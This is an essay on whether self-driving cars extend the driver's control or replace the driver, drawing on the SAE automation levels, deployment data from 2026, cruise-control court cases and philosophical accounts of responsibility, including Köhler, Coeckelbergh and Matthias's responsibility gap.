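# Whether self-driving cars extend the driver's control or replace the driver

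## What driving consists of and how much of it cars now do

A self-driving car is a motor vehicle that software drives for part or all of a trip. Carmakers automated driving gradually. The automatic gearbox took over changing gears, cruise control held a set speed, and later systems kept a distance from the car ahead and stayed in lane. Driverless taxis, in which nobody in the car drives, now run in a number of American and Chinese cities.

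Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about what this history means for the user of such a car. On the continuity view, using a self-driving car is another way of driving it, so the user keeps the driver's responsibility. On the replacement view, the car takes control from the human, and responsibility for driving passes to someone else, most obviously the manufacturer or the company that runs the car. On the shared-control view, users, makers, operators and regulators each have some control, and responsibility with it, in varying degrees.

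Suppose a system is steering a car and setting its speed while the woman in the front seat reads a message on her phone, and the car goes through a red light at a crossing and hits a cyclist. Whether she ran the red light is hard to say without knowing more. The manual may have told her to watch the road at all times, or the manufacturer may have told her that she could read until the car signalled otherwise. The car may also be a taxi she hailed, in which case she has no more control over its brakes than a bus passenger has. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell which of these was the case.

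### The layers of driving

Driving involves three levels of tasks, which engineers call strategic, tactical and operational. At the strategic level, a person decides whether, where and when to travel. At the tactical level, they choose manoeuvres such as pulling out, overtaking, giving way and stopping at a light. At the operational level, they make the small steering and pedal corrections that keep the car in its lane at a sensible speed.

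Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineers' association whose standard J3016 defines the levels of driving automation. The standard groups manoeuvres and controls together as the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. SAE International (2016) expressly excluded "determining whether, when and where to travel". On this definition, a person who watches the road is doing part of the task, even with both hands in her lap, and a system can perform the entire task without deciding anything about the journey. This gives the continuity view some support, since the user still decides on the trip. The replacement view is based on the manoeuvres and controls, where the user may be doing nothing.

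Familiar devices fall mostly at the bottom of the scale. An automatic gearbox takes over one part of working the controls, but the driver still steers, manages speed and watches the road. Anti-lock brakes also act on the controls, but only for moments when a wheel is about to lock. SAE's summary of the standard, *Automated Driving*, leaves such momentary systems off the scale because they do not change the human driver's role. That seems right, and it shows that the scale does not measure how independently a device acts. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a review of research on drivers and automation by Banks, Shaw and Large, gives electronic stability control, which counteracts skids, as an example of a truly autonomous system because it works without human intervention. Yet it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job.

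Cruise control is different because it works continuously. The original version holds a set speed but does not detect traffic ahead, so it will drive the car into the back of a slower lorry unless the driver brakes. Courts had to decide long ago who is responsible when a car speeds on cruise control. Adaptive cruise control slows for the vehicle ahead, and lane centring continuously corrects the steering. With any of these systems, the driver still decides when to overtake and whether the light is red.

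Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also automates manoeuvres. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes a car with this system navigating San Francisco streets, passing a construction zone and then parking. The software picks each manoeuvre, but the owner still sets the manner of driving by choosing one of five styles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max".

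A driverless taxi performs both lower layers completely and part of the top one. The passenger chooses the destination, but only within the area the company serves. In October 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet company behind the best-known American service, gave its service area in Las Vegas as 24 square miles.

### The SAE levels

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels. Most of them differ in who steers and sets the speed, who watches the road, or who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

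| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human, when the system signals |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
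| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

The names come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of the standard. In general usage, driver assistance covers everything up to Level 2, and automated driving starts at Level 3.

Plain cruise control does not qualify even as Level 1 automation. In the version of the levels that Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces, a Level 1 system steers or sets the speed "using information about the driving environment", and plain cruise control uses none. Adaptive cruise control does use such information, so it qualifies. Adaptive cruise control combined with lane centring is Level 2. *Levels of Automation*, from the American carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a traffic jam assistant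 that steers and controls speed in slow freeway traffic.

Levels 4 and 5 have identical rows in the table but differ in their operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. A Level 4 feature works only inside its domain, while a Level 5 feature would work wherever a human driver could manage.

SAE treats taking over when the system can't continue as a separate ability from driving, and having one does not guarantee having the other. A Level 3 system may drive well along a motorway but have no safe response of its own when a sensor fails or the motorway ends. It then issues a takeover request, a signal asking the human to resume driving, and someone has to be ready to act on it. A Level 4 system has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition by itself, for instance by pulling over and stopping. Newly Possible's *Driving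 Automation Definitions* draws the same distinction between trips on which you will need to drive, if prompted, to maintain safety and trips on which you will need to do so only to reach your destination. Sleeping through the prompt is dangerous on the first kind of trip but only delays you on the second.

### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most because the job of watching the road passes from the human to the system. At Level 2 the software may steer, brake and accelerate for the whole trip, but the human is still performing part of the dynamic driving task. At Level 3 the system performs all of it while it is on. If the car in the earlier example was operating at Level 2, the woman with the phone was neglecting her job when it went through the light, but at Level 3 watching for the light would not have been her job unless the system had asked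 her to take over. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 gives the software more to do but doesn't change her duty to watch the road, and the step from Level 3 to Level 4 relieves her only of having to be available to take over.

EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation* states that a Level 2 feature stays at Level 2 whatever the driver is doing. The level records what the designers expect of the human, and people often do something else. Banks and colleagues recount the first fatal crash of a Tesla in Autopilot mode, in Florida in May 2016, where investigators found that the system had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey. On SAE's scale he was the driver throughout, although in practice nobody was driving for much of the trip.

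Banks and colleagues also object to sorting automation into numbered levels at all. They argue that this is artificial because automation runs along a continuum, and the parts of one car can sit at different points on it. SAE's scheme partly answers this by applying the levels to features, so a single car may offer a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for motorway jams. But the 2021 revision, as the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the car at Level 4, which makes the border between those levels fuzzy even by SAE's own account. Competence is also a matter of degree that the levels don't measure, so a Level 2 system that makes a dangerous mistake every week has the same number as one that makes a mistake every ten years.

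The border between Level 2 and Level 3 survives the objection better than the others because it marks whose job it is to watch the road, and the system's competence does not settle that. A manufacturer can improve its software gradually, but at some point its instruction to the driver has to change from "watch" to "you need not watch", with no sensible instruction in between. It is a separate question whether blame and legal duties should change at the same point. SAE's summary calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", although some lawmakers have since built on similar distinctions.

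### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the red light?" can mean at least four things.

- Causal responsibility concerns what brought the harm about. A burst tyre can be causally responsible for a crash.
- Moral responsibility means being a fit target of blame or praise. A driver who texts through a red light deserves blame even if, by luck, the crossing is empty.
- Criminal liability means being open to punishment by the state. A Tesla driver faced a manslaughter charge, as TechSpot reported in 2026, after the car crashed into a Texas home in Full Self-Driving mode.
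- Civil liability means owing compensation. An employer commonly has to pay for a crash that its delivery driver causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

In ordinary driving, these senses of responsibility usually apply to one person, and everyday speech uses a single word for them all. With self-driving cars, they can apply to different parties. If software misread the light at the crossing, it is part of the cause on anyone's account, but nobody can sensibly blame or imprison it. The woman might deserve no blame and still owe money, or her insurer might owe it for her. Banks and colleagues pass on a warning that drivers could end up fully accountable for a system they have no control over. Philosophers also worry about a responsibility gap, where a machine's behaviour causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility for it. The cyclist could still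 be compensated in such a case, because a legal system can make someone pay without finding anyone to blame. Many arguments about self-driving cars slip from one of these senses to another, so it helps to check which one is meant.

### Deployment at the end of 2026

Most people who own a car with any driving automation have Level 2 driver assistance, which still requires them to watch the road. In China, Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports an industry ministry figure of 70.5 percent for passenger cars with Level 2 functions. The figure is a "penetration rate" for the year, so it is almost certainly a share of new cars and not of every car on the road. The first Level 3 cars have begun operating on Chinese public roads, but only in designated areas.

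Tesla's supervised system remains at Level 2, and the person behind the wheel is responsible for the vehicle at all times. Yet one owner described by TechSpot, a full-time Uber driver, estimates that he relies on it about 95 percent of the time. One enthusiast's guess is weak evidence about the average owner, but it shows that software can do much more of the driving than the Level 2 label suggests. Tesla used to require drivers to press on the steering wheel periodically to show they were paying attention; now a camera inside the car checks whether they are monitoring the road.

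Driverless taxis are far fewer but no longer experimental. Waymo, which operates at Level 4, went from 250,000 weekly paid rides in April 2025 to 500,000 in late March 2026, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch. The ride figure Waymo publishes has barely changed since, though its weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million miles. The service also opened to the general public in Dallas and Houston in August, and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October. Waymo counted 13 operating areas in total, five of which had included freeway driving (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

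Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November, after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market but kept its cars running on surface streets. An operational design domain can evidently shrink suddenly, and passengers have no part in the decision.

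Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, which it extended to Tampa and Orlando in July, but Electrek described the active fleet as extremely limited. Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese service, is larger. Yang (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, an article on Baidu's third-quarter results, reported that Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres during the quarter. Those cities include some where Baidu is still testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Apollo Go has a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet during the quarter, and its fully driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent over the previous quarter.

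Waymo drove further than that in California alone: 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in the same three months. Hubbard (2026) analysed the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and found a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September. The data also show that 47.9 percent of the quarter's miles had no rider aboard, so for nearly half the distance there was no user in the car who could count as its driver. Waymo's remote staff stepped in to help a car 161,824 times that quarter, about four times for every hundred rides.

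## The case that self-driving extends the driver's control

Motorists have handed parts of their work to machinery for decades and have gone on being drivers. Defenders of the continuity view argue that self-driving is more of the same. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Each earlier device took over a part of driving that the person at the wheel used to do.
2. Each time, the person who engaged the device remained the driver.
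3. A self-driving car differs from those devices only in how much of the driving it takes over.
4. So the person who engages a self-driving car remains its driver.

The argument's conclusion follows only if a difference in amount can never change who the driver is. This unstated assumption is the weakest part of the case.

### Support for the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that earlier devices, from the automatic gearbox to lane centring, took over work that people used to do themselves.

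The evidence that people remain drivers after switching these devices on comes mostly from police and courts. The California Highway Patrol says in a bulletin that the driver is responsible for the entire driving task at every level up to Level 2. In March 2026, the Colorado State Patrol reminded motorists that they would still get tickets for violations that happen while automation features are on.

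The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026) describes a drunk driver named Wang, in China's Zhejiang province, who fitted a device that mimicked the grip of hands on the steering wheel, set the car to drive and fell asleep in the passenger seat. Police found him after the car stopped in the middle of a road. A court jailed and fined him, and in February 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued the ruling as a "guiding case" for courts nationwide. The judges wrote that an assisted driving system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", so Wang still counted as the driver while asleep in the passenger seat. According to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026), human drivers keep primary responsibility until full autonomy arrives, which leaves open who will be responsible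 after that.

American prosecutors have taken a similar position after fatal crashes. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (JURIST, 2023), by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, describes two cases in which automation was controlling the steering, speed and brakes. The owner of a Tesla on Autopilot pleaded no contest to negligent homicide, and the safety driver of an Uber test car, facing the same charge, pleaded guilty to a felony. Uber described its car as Level 4, which in a finished product would require no human intervention. But Uber had assigned the safety driver to watch and intervene during the tests, and prosecutors held the driver responsible for doing so.

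The claim that self-driving differs from the older devices only in how much it does is more open to dispute, but it has some merit. Software that drives a whole trip operates the same steering, accelerator and brakes as those devices, and the user still decides whether and where to go. Tesla's supervised system already chooses every manoeuvre on many trips, yet Tesla and the police both still regard the user as the driver. If software can do that much without displacing the driver, it is fair to ask why doing the last few per cent would.

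Courts have also understood control broadly. Douma and Palodichuk (2012), in *Criminal Liability Issues Created by Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that under drink-driving laws a person can be in control of a car parked at the roadside while napping in the passenger seat with the keys in a pocket. On this understanding, control depends on what someone can do with a car, even if they are doing nothing with it.

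### Two speeding cases

In 1969 Milton Packin argued before the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court that he had not been driving his car because the cruise control had. Radar had clocked him at 69 mph in a 50 mph zone. *State v. Packin* (1969) records that he had the device repaired early that morning, set it at 50 and did not look at the speedometer afterwards. He testified that the car "took off" and that when he noticed the speed he stopped, or was stopping when a trooper flagged him down. He also argued that, if he was driving, setting the dial at 50 proved he had meant to keep to the limit.

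The judges rejected both arguments. A speeding conviction did not require intent to speed, so the setting of the dial was no defence. They also held that someone who "entrusts his car" to an automatic device is still the driver and is responsible for the device's failures. They reasoned that, for public safety, a motorist cannot escape a duty under traffic law by delegating the task to a machine.

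Packin had relied on an earlier case about brakes, the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Kremer* (1962). Richard Kremer had gone through a flashing red light in Minneapolis because his brakes failed. He had had no trouble with them before and did not know of any defect. The trial court accepted all this but convicted him anyway because the ordinance did not mention intent or knowledge. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It reasoned that legislators may punish people who did not mean to break the law, but the accused must at least have intended the act that broke it. Such strict offences make sense because people can usually avoid them by taking reasonable care. Kremer had not been negligent and had not intended to go through the light. The court added that a conviction could have been justified if he had simply failed to see the light.

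The New Jersey judges thought Packin's situation was clearly different. Kremer had no opportunity to correct the malfunction, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake" to disengage the cruise control and slow down.

Keith Baker, the defendant in *State v. Baker* (Court of Appeals of Kansas, 1977), was driving at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. He wanted to give evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that hitting the off and coast buttons and tapping the brakes had not worked immediately. He also wanted to show that he later had the device repaired. The trial judge refused to hear any of this evidence, convicted him and fined him $10 plus costs.

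Baker conceded on appeal that the state did not have to prove he intended to speed, but argued that his speeding was not a voluntary act. The Kansas judges agreed that an unforeseen event which he neither caused nor could prevent would be a valid defence, but did not think a faulty cruise control was such an event. Baker had chosen to drive and had switched the device on himself, and he was apparently able to stop when the police told him to. The judges reasoned that brakes and throttles are essential components of a car, and that their sudden failure differs from a fault in a device to which the driver has "voluntarily delegated partial control". They also rejected the argument that Baker was not the "driver" because the malfunction had taken away his "actual physical control" of the car.

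This decision is harsher than the one against Packin, because Baker had tried what the New Jersey judges said Packin should have done, and it had not worked at once. The distinction between brakes and cruise control also matters more in his case, although courts do not agree about brakes either. The Kansas judges cited an Ohio ruling that brake failure was no excuse for running a stop sign, even for a city bus driver who was not responsible for maintaining the brakes.

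### How far the rulings reach

The judges gave several reasons for holding Packin and Baker responsible, and some apply better than others to a car in which a device does all the driving.

The argument from voluntary delegation also applies to self-driving cars, since someone who sets off in one has chosen to entrust it completely to an automatic device. But the same argument would cover too many people. A taxi passenger also chooses to let someone else drive, and she doesn't get a ticket when the taxi speeds. The Kansas judges had a similar case from New York before them. The defendant had got into the car voluntarily, but he escaped conviction for entering private property because he was merely a passenger and the trespass was not his act.

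At Level 2, the user can still correct a fault, because she must watch the road and can brake. At Level 3, the user may be reading, as the manufacturer allows, and may learn of a mistake only after the car has made it. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi is not steering and has no brake. If the taxi suddenly runs a red light, her position is much closer to Kremer's than to Packin's.

The words "partial control" also fit driver assistance better than full automation. Baker had handed over his speed but was still steering and watching the road, whereas a person using full automation hands over the entire dynamic driving task. The contrast between essential components and optional devices may also favour the user of a car without a steering wheel or pedals, because its driving software is as essential as the brakes. In a privately owned car with ordinary controls, however, the owner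 still chooses to switch on self-driving, much as Baker chose cruise control.

A weaker version of the public safety argument still holds. Someone should have a duty to make the car obey the speed limit, whether or not a machine is driving, but that duty could fall on the company that designed or operates the car.

Both rulings also call for caution because they concern minor offences that require no guilty intention, so section 1's distinction between legal liability and moral responsibility applies. The Kansas judges were deciding whether Baker was guilty of speeding, and they said that the trial court might well have heard about the malfunction in "explanation and mitigation". One can accept their ruling and still think he deserved very little blame.

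A court could still extend the rulings. Widen and Koopman warn that a manufacturer's statement about what its system is designed to do does not settle criminal liability, so a court could hold the user of a Level 3 car responsible for a failure that happened while the automation was engaged. Legislators can remove the doubt, and Kansas has since passed a statute on driverless vehicles.

### Responsibility for using an instrument

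A philosophical version of the continuity view starts from tools and animals. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) asks who is morally responsible when a machine that acts partly on its own harms someone. Philosophers who see a responsibility gap argue that the machine cannot be responsible, and that its independence deprives people of the control or foresight that responsibility requires. Köhler replies that people are responsible for such machines in the same way as for anything they use as an instrument.

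He grants that a self-driving car is a limited kind of agent. It has representations of its surroundings and goals, and it acts on them. But it lacks the capacities needed for moral responsibility, so he calls it a "minimal agent", like an animal or a child. People have long used animals as instruments, such as horses for travel and dogs for guarding property, and they have norms for doing so. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must train them well enough for the work, make sure that their handlers can control them and warn buyers of the risks. The handler must protect bystanders and avoid uses that are too dangerous. If a dog attacks an innocent person, the fact that it acted by itself does not prevent us from judging whether the trainer or the handler neglected one of these duties.

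Köhler applies the same pattern to machines. Designers have to train and test them and install safety measures, while users have to learn about the risks and avoid modifications that increase them. Using Wang's device to fake a grip on the wheel would clearly breach that last duty. To show that the machine's agency makes no moral difference in itself, Köhler compares using a dog with using an unpredictable machine that is not an agent, each with a five percent chance of harming a bystander. The person who imposes the risk seems equally responsible in both cases.

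Köhler also responds to the worry that no one can foresee what a self-driving car will do. If nobody can predict what a machine will do and it could cause serious harm, choosing to use it is reckless, and the people who chose it are responsible for that. Self-driving cars are different because their designers test them until they are reasonably confident in them. The designers still cannot rule out every crash, just as no one can rule out all harm from a reliable dog. Users who know about the remaining risk are often responsible if it leads to harm, depending on how large the risk was and whether the designers did their part. If the risk was low and everyone took due care, Köhler thinks the harm is an accident for which no one is responsible. He sees no special responsibility gap in such cases, just as there is none when a well-maintained ordinary tool breaks.

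This account convincingly explains why automation need not make responsibility disappear. Köhler offers it as an alternative to Sven Nyholm's view that the human and the car act as collaborators. He objects that a car can take someone home without the two sharing any intention to drive there.

But the account supports the continuity view less than it may seem to. Köhler discusses two cases that he takes from Nyholm. In one, a person supervises the automated car they are travelling in and would take over if necessary. In the other, the car's makers monitor its performance and update it to fit their own judgement of how it should drive. Köhler holds the traveller responsible in the first case and the makers in the second. Both are using or supplying an instrument, and their responsibility depends on how much control they have, what risks they take and what care they owe. Someone can therefore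 use a car without having a driver's responsibility for it. A person who hails a driverless taxi uses it to get home, but has only slight duties as its user, such as checking for cyclists before opening the door.

Köhler's claim that users have more control over these machines than over animals also looks doubtful for cars. A rider can get to know a horse and correct it continually, while the owner of a self-driving car may have no way of knowing what the latest software update changed.

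### Mindell's history and his forecast

David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, argued in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that automation in difficult environments has repeatedly changed what people do without removing them. MIT News' *Robots and us* summarises his examples. Engineers expected fully automated submersibles to be the future of deep-sea exploration, but as communications improved, vehicles proved more effective with even a little human contact. The planners of the Apollo moon missions first imagined astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling many critical functions, including the landings, and the computer gave them finer control. Airliners can land themselves in some circumstances, yet pilots still manage the systems and constantly make small corrections.

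In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Mindell added that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than NASA's mainly because Soviet computers were less advanced. He took this as evidence that the most automated machine is not necessarily the most sophisticated. He recommended a "perfect five" on a ten-point scale of automation based on the work of his colleague Tom Sheridan, a level at which people and machines work together. For cars, that meant automation that does what its user wants and "only when I want it to do it". In cars built that way, self-driving would extend the driver's control.

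Mindell also predicted that fully driverless cars would find niches in well-controlled places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, but would not become the most successful kind of self-driving car. He pointed to the technical difficulty of Google's approach and said that people were uncomfortable with handing over driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

He was wrong about the niches. Google's project became Waymo, and Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that its driverless service was in 14 cities by early September 2026. Tens of thousands of people had signed up for access before it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, so many of them are comfortable enough letting a large corporation drive. Waymo's cars share city streets with everyone else, in much less controlled conditions than on a college campus.

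Mindell's claim about which kind of car would be most successful has held up better so far. Driver assistance is still far more common than driverless operation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calculates that Waymo roughly doubled in 2026 while cutting back in some places, and he does not expect driverless service in fifty American cities before 2028. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones also fits Mindell's warning that people on the spot notice things engineers did not foresee. Still, if Waymo keeps doubling every year, driverless operation may soon overtake driver assistance.

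Mindell's broader claim, that people remain somewhere in the system, has held up better than his forecast. Erik Stayton's MIT thesis on automated vehicles likewise concluded that the technology is "far more hybrid than is often recognized". Even driverless taxis have remote staff who step in when needed, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) noted of the American services. But this gives only limited support to the continuity view, which requires the user to be the one who remains in control. An astronaut landing on the moon was at the controls, whereas a taxi service's remote staff work for the company and the passenger may be asleep.

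Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that people choose what kind of progress to make. He doesn't think technology has a natural direction. If he is right, we can infer little about a driverless taxi from cruise control having extended the driver's control, because the taxi's designers may have set out to do something else.

### Whether small steps make a difference in kind

The continuity argument relies on an unstated assumption that if no single step replaces the driver, no series of steps does. The sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, has the same form. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but if you keep going, you eventually don't. Similarly, automating one more sub-task never seems enough to stop someone from being the driver, but repeating the step leads to the conclusion that a person asleep in the back seat is driving.

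The reasoning also works in reverse. A passenger in a driverless taxi is clearly not driving, and she is still a passenger if she can choose between a gentle and a brisk driving style. If we kept adding small choices and tasks, we could "prove" that someone at the wheel of an old car with a manual gearbox is a passenger too. Since the same kind of reasoning supports opposite conclusions, we cannot use the smallness of the steps to decide who the driver is.

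Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes, you could still be the one* argues that self-driving cars change the relation between control and responsibility. A driver named Packin switched on his cruise control and set its speed, so it made sense to hold him responsible for how fast the car went. In a self-driving car, the user shares control with the software and the engineers who designed it.

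Defenders of the continuity view can reply that a person can be in charge of a vehicle while doing little of the work. An autopilot and other systems fly a modern airliner for most of its time in the air, yet Quartz acknowledges that American regulations make the pilots responsible throughout. A pilot is in charge because she has authority over the aircraft and can take the controls. On this version of the view, the user of a self-driving car remains the driver as long as she has the same sort of authority over it, and the view doesn't need an argument from small steps.

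This is the best reply that defenders of the continuity view have, but it also limits the view's scope. Douma and Palodichuk ask whether the user of an autonomous car resembles a pilot on autopilot or a passenger, and their answer depends largely on the override button. If the user can override the car and has a duty to do so, her role is something like a pilot's. If the car can handle its own failures, the button may be there only to reassure her. They imagine a "take me home" button for drunk people that would switch off the override for the journey, since a drunk person with a working override might still be legally in control of the car. The example suggests that pressing a button can end a person's role as driver without changing how well the car drives.

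Lawmakers can draw a boundary even where no sharp natural one exists. The California Highway Patrol bulletin draws it at Level 3, where the driver is responsible for the dynamic driving task only until the system is engaged. An analysis for the California Senate describes a bill that would draw it at Level 4 for drink-driving offences, so that setting a Level 3 car in motion would still count as driving it. The two lines are compatible because a sober person may reasonably let a Level 3 system drive, but a drunk person can't be relied on to take over when alerted.

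A defender of continuity could also point to a difference from an ordinary taxi. A taxi passenger has no driver's duties because another human being has taken them on. Software can't take on duties or deserve blame, so perhaps the duties stay with the person who switched it on. But they could instead fall to the company that trains the software, decides where it may drive and changes it when it makes mistakes. On Köhler's own account, the makers of an instrument can be responsible for what it does.

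## The case that self-driving replaces the driver

A motorist who sets cruise control to 50 has decided how fast to go, and the device only works the throttle to hold that speed. A passenger who asks a driverless taxi to take her to the station decides almost nothing about the driving. Until the car arrives, its software repeatedly detects what is on the road, predicts where it will move and selects a response. Supporters of the replacement view think that delegating these judgements, rather than just their execution, matters more than how much work each machine does.

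Proponents argue that driving means judging from moment to moment how the car should respond to the road and making it do so. An automated driving system does all of that while it is engaged. They conclude that the person who engaged it is not driving, and that responsibility for the driving must rest with someone else, if it rests with anyone.

### Execution and judgement

One way to tell the two kinds of delegation apart is by whether the instruction specifies what counts as doing the job properly. When Milton Packin's cruise control took him to 69 mph with the dial at 50, the device had not done what he set it to do. But a careful trip and a reckless one can both fulfill the instruction "Take me to the station", so nearly everything that makes the driving good or bad has to come from somewhere else.

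Supporters of the replacement view should concede that adaptive cruise control blurs the distinction between extending the driver's control and replacing the driver. It slows for a lorry without being told to, which looks like a small judgement, yet nobody thinks the driver has stopped driving. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose work supporters can draw on, also accepts that automation comes in degrees, and his lecture slides list cruise control as automation that cars already have (Coeckelbergh, 2018).

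The concession does not defeat the replacement argument, because the driver is still watching the same lorry and can overrule the device. The change comes between Level 2 and Level 3, when judging the scene stops being any person's job. Supporters can also use this to answer the argument from small steps, because that job passes from the driver to the car all at once, however small the technical advance.

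### A child behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph along a street of parked vehicles, and a child steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in about a second and a half. A careful driver will usually have noticed that the van hides the pavement and started slowing down before the child appears, in case someone is there.

| | Cruise control | Level 2 system | Driverless taxi |
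|---|---|---|---|
| Who perceives the van and the child? | Driver | Software and driver | Software |
| Who judges what to do? | Driver | Software, with the driver ready to correct it | Software |
| Who acts? | Driver, by braking | Software, or the driver if the software fails to act | Software |

Plain cruise control would hold the car at 30 mph even with a child in its path, so the driver has to brake. At Level 2, the software may brake before the driver moves her foot. If it doesn't, she has about a second to notice and brake herself. The passenger in a driverless taxi has no part in the braking and may be looking at her phone.

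In a very similar case on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described the collision in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had got out of a car queuing near the school and run into the road in front of it, from behind a large Chevrolet. The Waymo, which had just dropped off a passenger, was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her, and she suffered minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

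No one was in the car to drive it, and the only person who helped operate it that morning became involved after the harm was done. The NTSB had not yet determined a cause, so it remains open whether 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school. We would ask a human driver why she chose that speed, but in this case no individual chose it.

### Losing control and losing touch with the road

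In 2016, Coeckelbergh described what happens to the user's responsibility in a self-driving car. He began with two conditions that go back to Aristotle. People are responsible for what they do only if they control it and know what they are doing. To meet the second condition, a driver must know how to work the pedals and also be aware of the road, the traffic and the people around her.

Coeckelbergh argues that the user of a fully automated car meets neither condition, because she does not control the car and does not really know what it is doing. She may know that such cars sometimes hit people, but not that a child is standing behind a particular van. He concludes that she has become a passenger, and passengers are not responsible for what the driver does.

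Coeckelbergh adds the condition that a driver must perceive the people around her as people to whom she owes care, because he thinks we are always responsible to someone. A driver passing a school may catch a child's eye and slow down, but someone reading in the back of an automated car has lost that engagement with the street. He doubts that the machine can make up for this loss because, even if it has control, it lacks the consciousness needed to recognise anyone as a person to whom it owes something.

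He doubts that anyone driving at 100 mph has a morally adequate awareness of their surroundings, and he points out that drivers are already hidden from one another inside their cars. In his view, automation makes an existing problem worse. He limits his conclusion to cars that take over completely. Where the automation is only partial, people may still exercise some responsibility, though he worries that those who drive less will be less skilled and attentive when they do.

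His point about knowledge needs a qualification, because ignorance excuses people only if they had no duty to find out. The woman reading her phone at Level 2 did not know about the red light either, but watching for it was her job. Not paying attention therefore reduces a user's responsibility only when someone has properly relieved her of the duty to pay attention, and whoever does so must be right that the car can drive without her.

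### Matthias's responsibility gap

If the user is not responsible and the machine cannot be, the manufacturer is the obvious candidate. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for some machines the manufacturer cannot be held responsible either.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias describes how responsibility is usually assigned for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. For example, if a candle burns down the house in normal use, the person using it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through the operating manual, because she can learn from it what the machine will do.

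Learned behaviour upsets this arrangement. A programmer writes the statements in a conventional program and can inspect and correct them. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as many numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers can only test the network and observe what it does.

Some machines also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so even thorough testing before sale cannot establish how they will behave later. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's overall performance will become as good as possible in the long run, but could not have predicted that wait.

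Matthias thinks the human supervision that might keep someone in control is often impossible. The machine may work too fast, have better information than the person overseeing it, or operate where its makers cannot see it. He concludes that if nobody could predict or correct the machine's behaviour, nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible for it. He does not expect society to give up such machines, so it will have to deal with harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

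Matthias's main examples are a Mars rover, a lift, a cancer-diagnosis program and a robot dog. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a chapter on whether responsibility gaps exist, applies his conclusion to a self-driving car that hits someone. It names Robert Sparrow as another philosopher who would say that no one can be held responsible.

The conclusion applies to a self-driving car only if the crash results from something the system learned that its makers could not have discovered by reasonable testing. It also requires that nobody was in a position to correct the mistake in time and that nobody was careless in putting the system on the road. For the strongest version of the argument, the system must also keep learning by itself after its release.

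Waymo's cars do not seem to fit that last condition. In December 2025 the company told the American vehicle safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A company that changes the behaviour of thousands of cars with an update keeps much more control over its product than the maker of a lift that keeps adjusting itself. But Matthias's point about trained networks still stands. To the extent that driving software consists of them, engineers can't tell by examining it what the car will do beside a parked van.

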